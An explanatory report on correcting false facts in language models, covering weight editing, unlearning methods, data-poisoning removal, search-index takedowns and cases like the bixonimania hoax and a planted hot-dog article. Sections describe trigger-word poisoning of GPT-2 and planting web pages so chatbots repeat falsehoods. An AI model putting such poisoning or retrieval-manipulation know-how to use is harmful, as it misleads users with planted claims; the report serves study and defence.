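The full results for Llama 3.1 8B show where AlphaEdit fell furthest behind. The figures are percentages of correct answers after editing the model on the full question set.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 14.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 46.4 | 16.0 |

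The locality scores are very low for every method because even the unedited model answered few of the questions correctly. It scored 14.3, so AlphaEdit's 8.4 is a loss of about two-fifths.

Portability is the more serious problem for corrections. An edited model might well say Eldmere was founded in 1784 but still put its 250th anniversary in 1998. SCR did much better, presumably because a model can work from a sentence in its prompt, but it still got more than half of these questions wrong.

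An edit made under the name "Eldmere" doesn't necessarily update everything in the weights that depends on the date. If the model has also learned that the neighbouring town is 12 years younger than Eldmere, that statement can survive and contradict the corrected year. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues found that claims they planted with AlphaEdit rarely affected the model's work on related tasks.

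Edits can also spread to facts that they shouldn't change. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) arranged facts in economics, physics, history and biology into hierarchies, from broad concepts at the top to specific cases at the bottom. They edited 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters using AlphaEdit, then tested them with direct, reversed and multi-step questions. Edits often altered related facts unintentionally, especially when made near the top of a hierarchy. Adding more examples of a change could make a model contradict itself. Historical facts were harder to update than facts in some other subjects.

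The worked example shows how an edit can miss some consequences of the new fact and also change neighbouring facts that should stay the same. A change to W affects names whose keys resemble Eldmere's, whether or not anything about them follows from Eldmere's charter.

Some of these failures may come from the facts that researchers chose. Ren and colleagues mostly used question sets that replace true answers with false ones. In one case, they edited a reasoning model to say that Darius III of Persia was the spouse of Atreus. The model started from that answer, then rejected it because Atreus was a Greek king. This counted as a failed edit, though the model's objection was correct. The model's other knowledge would often support a true correction. Still, Yang and colleagues also got poor results when they edited in true answers, and a model that has learned almost nothing else about Eldmere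 has little knowledge to support 1784.

### Why a small edit might do wide damage

For each text that a model processes, a layer produces a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). Across many texts, these lists vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Ren and colleagues theorize that editing a few weights can harm so much else because a change too small to matter in a direction with a lot of variation can swamp a direction with little.

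To measure this, they take the lists for n texts and find the main directions of variation by a standard calculation, singular value decomposition. Each direction k gets a number σₖ (sigma), and the typical size of the signal in that direction is σₖ ÷ √n. If an edit moves the layer's output by cₖ in the same direction, its relative effect is:

> Rₖ = |cₖ| ÷ (σₖ ÷ √n) = √n|cₖ| ÷ σₖ

Suppose there are 10,000 texts, so √n is 100. A strong direction with σ = 500 has a typical signal of 500/100 = 5, and an edit that moves it by 0.01 gives R = 0.01/5 = 0.002. A weak direction with σ = 0.1 has a typical signal of 0.1/100 = 0.001, so the same movement gives R = 0.01/0.001 = 10. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, σ was about 130 million times larger in the strongest direction than in the weakest.

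In the worst case, every edit pushes a weak direction the same way, and R grows in proportion to the number of edits. Random pushes would partly cancel out, so R would grow only with the square root of that number.

The argument needs three assumptions.

- Some directions are very weak. The measurements support this.
- One edit is small enough for the layer's output to change roughly in proportion to it. This mostly held in the models like Llama, but less well in an older type of model, T5.
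- The directions stay roughly the same as edits accumulate. The strong ones did for a while, but the weak ones often shifted almost at once.

The third assumption is a problem because the theory is about the weak directions. Ren and colleagues reply that shifting directions would make the damage worse than their formula predicts. That may be true, but then the formula no longer describes what is happening.

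R is also poor at separating harmful edits from harmless ones. A single edit by ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit pushed R above 1 in nearly all of the 4,096 directions at most of the layers measured, yet AlphaEdit still worked after the full sequence of edits. MEND, a method that trains a second model to make the edits, pushed R above 1 in at most 14 directions per layer and scored zero after ten edits. The measurement itself may be faulty, because the average movement from layer 10 to layer 30 was the same to two decimal places for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which would be unlikely for three different methods.

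As R rose over a series of edits, ROME and MEMIT did worse on the edited questions (rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96), while AlphaEdit's performance showed no clear link to R. Both R and the damage tend to increase with every edit, so the correlations don't show that one causes the other. Ren and colleagues present the theory as a hypothesis to be tested.

The damage they measured doesn't depend on the theory. They edited a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. Its average score was 53.5 per cent before editing. Editing with ROME lowered the score to 50.7 per cent after 10 edits and to zero after 100. With AlphaEdit, it was still 53.1 per cent after 100 edits, so changing weights doesn't necessarily cause severe damage to reasoning.

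### The case for editing

Editing is fast. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, took about nine hours, or roughly three seconds each. Ren and colleagues measured about 14 seconds per edit for AlphaEdit. These times exclude confirming the right answer, testing the edited model and installing it for users, which would probably take much longer.

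After the edit, the model can answer without searching. In the tests on Llama 3.1 8B, an AlphaEdit model answered in about 0.8 seconds, while SCR took about 1.7 seconds. An edit can also help with questions that don't trigger a search.

The results are most encouraging for correcting a few urgent facts. After a single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 8B answered about 80 per cent of the edited questions correctly, but only 48 to 71 per cent of the reworded ones. A developer correcting ten false statements could test every edit, discard the failures and try again with other settings, which should give better results than these averages, at least for the wordings tested.

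A developer could also combine editing with a store of corrections, but more edits seem to make the store less useful. After 10 edits, AlphaEdit with SCR's lookup got 44 per cent of the portability questions right, against 48 per cent for SCR alone. After edits for the full question set, the combination got 27 per cent right and SCR alone got 46 per cent. Extensive editing apparently made the model worse at reasoning from text in its prompt.

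If a company publishes a model's weights before and after an edit, anyone can subtract one set from the other to see which grids of numbers changed. This is a better record than most corrections to a model would leave, but it can't show whether the model still answers 1748 to some wordings of the question, or whether the new fact is true. Meng and colleagues warn that people could use the same technique to insert misinformation.

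An edit also applies to only one set of weights, so the developer may have to repeat it on the next model.

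## Experiments on unlearning false material

To edit Eldmere's founding date, a developer has to know that the right year is 1784. Unlearning requires only the text that taught the model 1748 (the forget set), and an algorithm then trains the model to stop producing it. This could help when nobody has established the truth, or when a story is invented and has no correct version to replace it.

Removing a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one. Suppose a model gives the wrong year, 1748, a probability of 80 per cent and the right year, 1784, a probability of 2 per cent, and spreads the other 18 per cent over dozens of other years. If unlearning removes 1748 and leaves the rest in the same proportions, 1784 rises to only 10 per cent, and the model gives another wrong year nine times out of ten.

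### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, changing the weights at each step to make the unwanted text less probable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent on its own soon ruins a model, which begins to write gibberish. The method tries to lower the logarithm of the text's probability, which has no lower limit, so each step can change the weights as much as the last, however improbable the text has become.

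Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), lowers this loss instead:

> loss for one text = (2 ÷ β) × log(1 + (p now ÷ p before)^β)

Here "p now" is the probability the model currently gives the unwanted text, and "p before" is the probability the original model gives it. The ratio starts at 1 and falls towards 0. Because of the added 1, the loss can't fall below zero. The number β (beta) sets how soon the updates weaken, and as β nears zero the method approaches gradient ascent. The factor 2 ÷ β makes the first step exactly as strong as a step of gradient ascent.

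The two methods compare as follows when β = 1 and 1748 starts at 80 per cent. "Push" is the strength of a step relative to gradient ascent.

| Probability of 1748 | Gradient ascent loss | Gradient ascent push | NPO loss | NPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.22 | 1 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 8% | −2.53 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.8% | −4.83 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, the distance from the original model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. A weakness of NPO, visible in the top row of the table, is that it initially gives every text equal weight, however well the model had learned it. *Simplicity Prevails* criticises NPO for this and for distributing its updates unevenly between texts that are easy and hard to forget.

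Both methods usually come with a retain set, which is text that the model should go on predicting well. The developer adds the ordinary training loss on that text, multiplied by a number λ (lambda) that sets how much protection it gets:

> total loss = loss on the forget set + λ × ordinary loss on the retain set

The retain set protects the model's general abilities, but it can't make the replacement answer true. Zhang and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors, one of whom was Hina Ameen, a geology author born in Karachi. When asked for this author's name, the model repeated a meaningless syllable after gradient ascent with a retain set. After NPO with a retain set, it replied in a fluent sentence that the author was Adeel Ahmed Riaz. That answer would be adequate for protecting privacy, but not for correcting a falsehood, because it would replace one false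 answer with another.

The retain set doesn't guarantee thorough forgetting either. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used four older methods to make a model forget a tenth of the invented authors, and compared each result with a model that had never read about them. Gradient ascent alone reduced the model's usefulness score to zero. With a retain set, the score was 0.589, close to the comparison model's 0.614. But all four unlearned models differed clearly from the comparison model in a statistical test.

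### Whether the truth comes back

In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) directly tested unlearning on false facts. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, and Llama 3 8B got about 66 per cent of them right. GPT-4 then wrote 3,000 passages containing false claims about these people, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. Each false claim appeared about 60 times, and some versions of the passages also included true facts about unrelated subjects. Training on the version with the most unrelated facts cut the model's accuracy to 44 per cent.

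The researchers then ran three unlearning methods on those passages, without supplying correct information. NPO raised accuracy to 64 per cent, recovering about nine-tenths of what the model had lost. Gradient ascent lowered it further, to 38 per cent. The third method, which pushes the model's predictions on the passages away from its earlier ones, as measured by KL divergence, left accuracy almost unchanged at 45 per cent.

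A closer look at a similar run shows what happened to facts that the model knew before training on false material but got wrong afterward.

| Method | Right answer came back | A different wrong answer | The planted answer stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| KL divergence | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| Gradient ascent | 21% | 66% | 12% |

Gradient ascent removed 88 per cent of the planted answers and NPO removed 94 per cent. But gradient ascent also spoiled 32 per cent of the answers that had stayed right through the false training, while NPO spoiled 4 per cent. Testing only for the planted answers would have missed most of the difference between the two methods.

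So the true facts had survived the training on false material, and NPO recovered them. This worked best for kinds of fact that the model had originally known well, such as people's citizenship and languages, because NPO cannot recover a fact that the model never learned. It mostly failed for causes of death and awards.

The set-up also made recovery easier than it would be for an error from pretraining, which is stored in the model's original weights. Here, the false training changed only a small set of added weights, and the unlearning changed the same kind of weights, so the original weights, which held the true facts, stayed the same.

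Limiting the forget set to false statements can help some unlearning methods. In one comparison, when Rezaei and colleagues removed the unrelated true facts from the forget set, accuracy rose from 42 to 58 per cent after the KL method and from 35 to 48 per cent after gradient ascent, but fell from 63 to 60 per cent after NPO. A developer using one of the weaker methods therefore has reason to put only the travel blog's sentence with the wrong year in the forget set, and to leave out its description of the market.

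The researchers also tested a messier kind of corruption. They replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with those of five of the famous people, so that a statement about someone named John, for example, became a statement about Mandela. Accuracy on those five people fell from 67 to 31 per cent, and the best method raised it to only 32 per cent.

### Gone or only hidden

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) sets a strict standard for removal. By this standard, a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if its weights look the same as they would if the true answer were 1949.

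"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" uses a relearning test to check whether unlearning erases facts or only teaches a model not to state them. The researchers chose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and unlearned all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and asked it about the rest. If unlearning had erased everything, this retraining would not bring back the remaining facts. If the model had only learned not to answer, retraining it on some of the facts might lead it to answer questions about all of them again.

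The experiments tested gradient ascent with a retain set, training on wrong answers, and a method that scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. In Llama 3 8B, retraining on 628 questions restored at least 88 per cent of the accuracy of the original model, which had the same retraining. This held for every method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. The questions were multiple choice, so a model that only guessed would still have scored something, but far less than 88 per cent of the original accuracy.

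Most of these facts were true, but the researchers treated them as unwanted. There is no obvious reason why a false date would be easier to remove from a model's weights. Deeb and Roger also found that tests on facts added by later training may overstate how robust unlearning is for facts from pretraining. This is another reason not to expect a model to recover from a falsehood learned in pretraining as well as models did in *RESTOR*.

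More recently, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* also reported that a model can appear to forget and then return to its old behaviour after a little further training. However, recovery scores can overstate how much knowledge has returned. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined the recovered answers on a test of hazardous knowledge and judged only 40 to 47 per cent of them genuine. The others came with contradictory reasoning or broken text.

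Relearning is a serious problem for dangerous information because somebody may want it back, but hardly anyone would retrain a model to recover an ordinary falsehood, such as the wrong age of Eldmere. A bigger practical worry with such falsehoods is that they can return without anyone trying to restore them. Companies often compress a model by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* reports that models unlearned with methods meant to preserve their other abilities kept an average of 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after compression to four bits per weight.

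According to the paper, this happens because developers keep the changes to the weights small to protect everything else the model has learned. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.48 to 0.46, and compression then rounds to the nearest tenth. Both values become 0.5, so compression undoes the change. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* replicated the finding on Llama 3.1 8B and extended the tests to pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. A developer who tests the full model and then releases a compressed one may never notice that the error has come back.

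In the Mount Fuji example described earlier, the model revealed an unlearned fact by confidently affirming related ones. Wei and colleagues found that related facts could reveal an unlearned one even when the model had little confidence in them.

Which facts survive unlearning seems to depend on the method. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter and of US senators from four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. They scored each question by how well connected the people and things in it were to the rest of the subject. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). Training on bland replacement text weakened this tendency (0.16 to 0.33). After gradient ascent with a penalty to protect other knowledge, well-connected facts were slightly less likely to survive than isolated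 ones (−0.14 to −0.25).

Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent affects them repeatedly. If that is right, an isolated error like 1748 is more likely to survive gradient ascent than a famous one.

Measured recall also depends on how the questions are worded. When the researchers rewrote questions to name more of the related people and things, recall rose from 11 to 69 per cent after the replacement-text method but fell from 13 to 4 per cent after gradient ascent. The extra names may have worked partly as hints, but a tester who asked only the plain questions would have missed most of what the replacement-text model retained.

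### Removing poison when every bad example is known

Data poisoning is a stricter test of unlearning because it changes a model's behaviour rather than leaving a memorised sentence, and Yoon and colleagues consider it especially informative for that reason. A model can avoid repeating a poisoned document and still show the behaviour it learned from that document.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that they had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training, which would be an enormous amount for a large commercial model. In one attack on GPT-2, the planted reviews trained the model to give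 a chosen verdict whenever a review contained a trigger word, such as "Disney".

No method removed every kind of poison. The simplest one, further training on the clean examples, worked well against poison that lowers accuracy in general. With 1.5 per cent of the images poisoned, it raised the image classifier's accuracy from 81.7 to 87.7 per cent, close to the 89.2 per cent of a retrained model. It typically failed against poison aimed at particular cases, even when overall accuracy looked good. Results also differed between models, as gradient ascent reduced two kinds of poisoning in the image classifier but brought no similar improvement in GPT-2.

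The usual check for unlearning missed much of the removed examples' remaining influence. It measures whether the model still predicts those examples unusually well, and most methods passed. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used a more sensitive check. Before training, they added slight random noise to some examples and recorded it. After unlearning, the model's responses still matched that noise.

They propose two reasons for the failures. The first is that poisoned examples shift the weights further than ordinary ones do, so undoing the shift takes more steps. The second is that the shift lies in a direction in which clean examples hardly move the weights, so more clean data doesn't reverse it. They tested these ideas only on much simpler models, but the second fits a result from Zhang, Rando and colleagues, who planted false comparisons of rivers and printers and found that they survived later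 training on other subjects. Training on accurate text about other towns would therefore probably do little to correct false claims about Eldmere.

These failures may overstate the difficulty of removing honest mistakes, because attackers design poison to be hard to remove. The eight methods also did not include NPO, which did best on false facts. On the other hand, nobody correcting misinformation will have a complete list of the bad examples.

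### When only some of the bad text is known

A fact-checker or complaint usually identifies a claim and a few pages that carry it, but not the reworded and translated copies. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) write in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* that it is often unclear which training texts gave a model its information about a person or event, and that those texts may no longer be accessible.

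Random checks will usually miss a rare false claim. If six pages in a huge collection give the wrong year and a developer inspects a random 1 per cent of the collection, the chance of seeing at least one of them is about 6 per cent.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues studied this situation with image classifiers in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024). In one experiment, they added a small patch of white pixels to 500 of 50,000 training images and gave all 500 the same wrong label, so the model learned to give that label to any image with the patch. In another, they swapped the labels on many images of cats and dogs. They then ran unlearning methods on the models, with between 10 and 100 per cent of the altered images identified.

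With the white patch, even retraining from scratch without the bad images found so far brought no improvement until the researchers had identified at least 80 per cent of all the bad images. The ones they had missed were enough to teach the model the same error again. With cats and dogs, retraining improved the model steadily as they identified more. Most unlearning methods try to imitate retraining, so they tended to fail in the same way. Part of the problem is that these methods train on the retain set to protect the model, and that set still contains the bad examples nobody has found.

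Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter unusually much to the forget set, did much better with the patch. It removed the effect with only a tenth of the bad images identified, but lowered accuracy on unaffected images by about 9 percentage points in one collection and 3 in another. It did not help with the confusion between cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues found that the patch relied on a few weights with extreme influence, while the confusion was not concentrated in this way. A follow-up paper, *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024), cut the average loss of accuracy for patch poisoning from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent.

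Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain the pattern by how much the bad examples resemble each other. If the examples all follow the same rule, a few that remain can restore the whole rule, whereas if each is a separate error, one that remains restores only that error.

Misinformation can consist of many separate errors or of one claim repeated many times. If a database has random typing errors in the dates of 500 towns, a developer who finds half of the errors can hope to fix about half of the dates. If thousands of sites repeat a hoax, finding half of the copies may have almost no effect. Eldmere's six pages also repeat one claim, but any copy the developer missed might be too little text for the model to learn it, since the planting experiments described earlier needed far more.

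These results are about pictures. Goel and colleagues assumed that nobody knows what kind of error the bad data contains, but a developer correcting a reported falsehood in text has the advantage of knowing the claim, and can use a language model to look for other wordings of it. Yamashita and colleagues didn't search the training text. They asked the model to write down what it had learned about a subject, then trained it to unlearn those statements. Their aim was to erase the whole subject, but a developer could put only the false statements in the forget set. This would miss any version of the error that the model didn't write down.

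Removal alone can produce the right answer when only two answers are possible. In a medical experiment on scans of lymph nodes, labeled either cancer or no cancer, a method that pushes the model away from its old answers did well with few of the bad images identified, because the model had only one other answer to give. The same applies to a question like "Did the amendment pass?" But "When was Eldmere founded?" has many possible answers, so if the developer knows the right one, it makes more sense to teach it to the model than to hope the model produces it after removal.

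### When the claim is still on the web

Even if unlearning removed every trace of 1748 from the weights, a search could still put the travel blog's version in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning*. They argue that a model able to learn from its prompt can use removed knowledge as soon as somebody supplies it there, so even exact unlearning can't control what the model does with it. They conclude that companies will also need to filter content. They were mainly concerned with knowledge that a model should not use at all, such as dangerous instructions, which a user has to find and paste into the prompt. When a falsehood is on a live web page, the search system finds it and adds it to the prompt automatically, even if the user only wanted to know a date.

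Unlearning may even make a model more likely to accept false claims that it retrieves. In the experiments on conflicting sources, models sometimes kept a right answer when a page contradicted it, but a model with no answer of its own cannot do this. If the developer puts every document that mentions a hoax into the forget set, the model also unlearns the fact checks, and it may no longer recognise the hoax when a search returns it. For false claims, unlike dangerous instructions, it is better for a model to know the claim and know that it is wrong.

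A filter has a related difficulty. If it blocks 1748 in answers about Eldmere, the chatbot can't explain to a confused reader of a travel blog that the blog has the wrong year.

### Models built so that material can be removed

All these methods try to remove material from weights that store everything together. A developer can instead train a model to keep some material separate from the start.

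One approach reserves some of a network's neurons and switches them off after training. In example-tied dropout, which Schoepf and colleagues tested as an unlearning method, all training examples share most of the neurons, but each example also has a few of its own. Switching off these individual neurons removes what the network learned only from single examples. This worked well for isolated errors but failed for errors that many examples share, because the shared neurons learn those. The same paper introduces REM, which adds new neurons after training, steers the effect of the bad data into them, including bad data that nobody has found, and then switches them off. REM was the only method that performed well on both isolated and shared errors, with anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent of the bad data identified. So far the tests cover only small image classifiers.

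Language models can keep whole documents outside the weights. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) built *SILO* by training a model with 1.3 billion parameters only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Other text goes into a separate store, which the model searches while writing. Deleting a document from the store ends its influence on later answers, since the weights never learned from it. Without the store, the model was much worse than one trained on a broader collection at predicting kinds of text that its own training had not covered. Adding the store closed about 90 per cent of that gap, but searching it for every answer takes extra computation.

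Limited-memory language models, which Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues introduced in 2025, keep individual facts in a database instead of in the model's weights. During pretraining, the model learns to look up a value, such as a founding year, but isn't trained to predict the value itself, so it gets no practice in memorising it. To correct Eldmere's date, the developer would change one database entry from 1748 to 1784. This removes the error and supplies the correct date, and anyone with access to the database can read the entry. The models were small, with fewer than 400 million parameters, though their results on standard tests were competitive with those of considerably larger ordinary models. The training text also has to be marked up with lookups, and the model can still memorise a fact that is left unmarked.

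*FlexOlmo*, by Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), separates data by owner. Each owner trains a module on its own documents, starting from a shared public model, and the modules then work together without further joint training. Leaving out a module removes that owner's data from the system. In tests on 31 tasks, with models of up to 37 billion parameters, adding the modules improved on the public model by an average of 41 per cent, a gain that would be lost if they were all left out. Removing a module would make sense if a publisher's whole archive had proved unreliable, but it is too coarse a method for correcting one wrong date. It also couldn't remove the travel blog's text, because text from the open web goes into the shared model that every version keeps.

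## Cases where the false web page was changed or taken down

The travel blogger can correct Eldmere's founding year on the blog in a few seconds, but chatbots that search the web may keep giving 1748 until the search companies update their stored copies of the page.

### What the page's owner can do

Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool* lists the ways to remove a page permanently from Google's search results. The owner can delete the page or the false text, put the page behind a password, or add a noindex tag, a line of code telling search engines not to list it. After a deletion, the server should return a 404 ("not found") or 410 ("gone") error code for the old address.

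None of this affects the index until the page is crawled again. Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex* explains that Google has to crawl the page to see the tag. Google also advises against using robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, to remove a page. If robots.txt blocks a crawler from the blog, the crawler can't read a noindex tag or the corrected year.

An owner in a hurry can use Google's Removals tool to hide the page from search results before correcting it. A request usually takes up to a day, though Google may refuse it. The block lasts about six months, and Google can keep crawling the page during that time. If the blogger hid the page in March and forgot to correct it, 1748 could be back in the results in September.

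The block covers only the addresses that the owner submits. Many sites show the same text at several addresses, and each address needs its own request. Google gives the example of a forum post with four addresses. Two addresses can count as different even if the only difference is one capital letter.

### What everyone else can do

Eldmere's archivist doesn't own the blog, so they can't use the Removals tool on it. Anyone with a Google account can use Google's *Refresh Outdated Content tool*, but only for pages that have already disappeared or changed significantly. Google tells people not to use it for a page they simply think is wrong.

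Even after the blogger fixes the date, the archivist's request might fail, because two swapped digits may not count as a significant change. Google can take a few days to process a request. If it approves the request, it removes the snippet (the short extract under the link), but the page can still come up in searches until the crawler next visits it.

A search company can also remove a page on its own initiative. Google does this to some sites for spam, and it now counts attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search engine as spam. An honest mistake about a founding date isn't spam, so this wouldn't help Eldmere.

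Delisting for legal or privacy reasons starts with a request from the person the page is about. People can't delete a page they don't own, but they can ask Google to remove personal information about them from its results. The page stays online, as it did under the European ruling described earlier. A town's founding date isn't personal information, so the archivist's best option is probably to email the blogger.

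### How long a change takes

Google tells site owners that crawling can take from a few days to a few weeks, and that repeated requests don't speed it up. But a passage Google added to its guide *AI features and your website*, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Troubleshooting On Blocking Content From AI Mode & AI Overviews* (2025), gives a range of several days to several months. Google's page on the noindex tag also says it can take months, depending on a page's importance, so a little-read travel blog would probably wait longer than a newspaper.

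These estimates of when a crawler will visit can't be used to work out how long a chatbot will keep repeating a sentence after its page has changed. The chatbot's maker may keep its own copy of the page, or the model may have learned the sentence in training. Measuring the delay would require editing a page and then asking each chatbot the same questions every day until the answers changed. The published accounts of the cases below don't include such a record.

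It has also become harder to see which version of a page Google holds. Google used to link to its cached copies from the search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Removal Tool Drops Cache Updates* (2024) reported that Google had removed those links, had stopped taking requests to update the copies, and planned to drop the feature.

### More than one index

Google's removal tools affect only Google Search. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, says in its guide *How to Remove URLs From Google Search (5 Methods)* that Microsoft's Bing has a similar tool, which blocks a page for three months. Other chatbots may use yet another index, so Eldmere's wrong date could disappear from one assistant's answers but remain in another's.

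A single company can also have several controls. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026) describes a setting Google announced in June 2026 that lets site owners keep their pages out of its AI search features. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* says the setting does not affect training. Another control, Google-Extended, determines whether Google may use a page to train future Gemini models or to supply text for answers in the Gemini app. An owner who used only the new setting could therefore remove a page from AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, but the Gemini app could still use it.

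Correcting a page that makes a false claim is usually better than hiding it, because the chatbot can then read the right year instead of having nothing to read.

### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented a condition called bixonimania to see whether language models would repeat it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two preprints, which are studies posted before peer review. The supposed symptoms were sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids, caused by blue light from screens.

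The first blog post went up on 16 March 2024. A preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 26 April and put the prevalence at roughly 1 in 90,000 people. The other preprint, *Bixonimania*, by the imaginary researchers Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), appeared on 6 May and described a clinical trial.

The team filled the papers with clues that they were fake. *Bixonimania* describes a trial that recruited "fifty made-up individuals", some with skin types Q to Z, though the medical scale runs from I to VI. The "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which are mostly green, yellow and red. The listed funder was the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*.

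By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light. ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might fit. Smithsonian magazine notes that some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

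Answers to questions that did not name the disease are better evidence that the hoax had reached the chatbots. A model asked about an unfamiliar medical word might make up a plausible meaning, but it would be unlikely to invent the word "bixonimania" by chance. However, in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that the models first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

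### Search or training

Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax with language model training in mind. She told Scientific American that she started from the web archive Common Crawl, and that she was surprised the blogs and preprints were picked up "immediately". She also said that chatbots now take in live information from the web.

The answers in April 2024 more likely came from live search than from training. To have learned about bixonimania in training, a model would have needed text from the second half of March or later, and its developer would have had to finish training and release it within weeks. Claude Fable 5.1, by comparison, came out about two months after the end of its cutoff month. At most three of the four hoax documents were also online by the end of April, while the planting experiments described earlier needed hundreds or thousands of documents. Copilot was part of Microsoft's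 search engine, so it could have found the hoax documents by searching.

Answers from 2025 and 2026 are harder to trace, because by then the pages had been online long enough to enter the training text of newer models. Testing the models with web search switched off would have helped show whether the answers came from the web or from training, but neither Smithsonian magazine nor Scientific American mentions such a test.

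### How the disease entered a medical journal

On 27 November 2024, the journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. The study described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and cited a source for it. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made models more likely to treat the disease as real, since a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but nobody compared models' answers with and without the article.

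*Cureus* retracted the study on 30 March 2026, after an inquiry from the journal *Nature*, according to the newsletter aicentral. *Nature* published its report on the hoax on 7 April. Three days later the preprint server withdrew the paper by Izgubljenovic and colleagues, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". The paper had been online for just over 23 months. The server has also taken down the machine-learning preprint.

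ChatGPT's answers were changing before the withdrawal. Futurism reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as probably "made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific", then described it as a real disease when asked again a few days later. Anyone who asked only the first time would have concluded that the error was gone. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information.

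### Copies that outlived the takedown

The withdrawal changed the page on the preprint server, but other copies remained. One web search index still held the full text of *Bixonimania* in a copy stored on 29 April 2026, 19 days after the withdrawal. That copy included the mention of Sideshow Bob funding and had no withdrawal notice. A chatbot using that index could have retrieved the paper with no sign that it had been withdrawn. The Internet Archive, which saves old versions of web pages, has a copy of the machine-learning preprint from January 2026.

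Copies of the journal article made before 30 March 2026 present bixonimania as a real condition that researchers are still studying, and have no retraction notice. A developer that collected web pages at any point in the two years before that date could also have included the preprint or the article in its training text.

By the time of the withdrawal, news stories were explaining the hoax, and bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page. A search for the name is likely to find these pages, which probably helps a chatbot identify the disease as fake. But commentary can also introduce new errors. In May 2026, a widely shared thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. aicentral traced the number to OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions of any kind ChatGPT receives each day.

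A model can give the right answer even if the false page stays up, because it finds the debunks or learns from them in training. A takedown can make this less likely if the host deletes the page without explanation. The preprint server did better by keeping a notice at the old address with the date and reason for the withdrawal, which a crawler can read and a chatbot can cite.

### A hot-dog champion in 24 hours

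In early 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested whether AI chatbots would repeat a falsehood found through web search. He spent about 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", in which he ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship he had invented. Within 24 hours, Google's AI tools and ChatGPT were repeating his claims. The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026) adds that Claude reportedly wasn't fooled.

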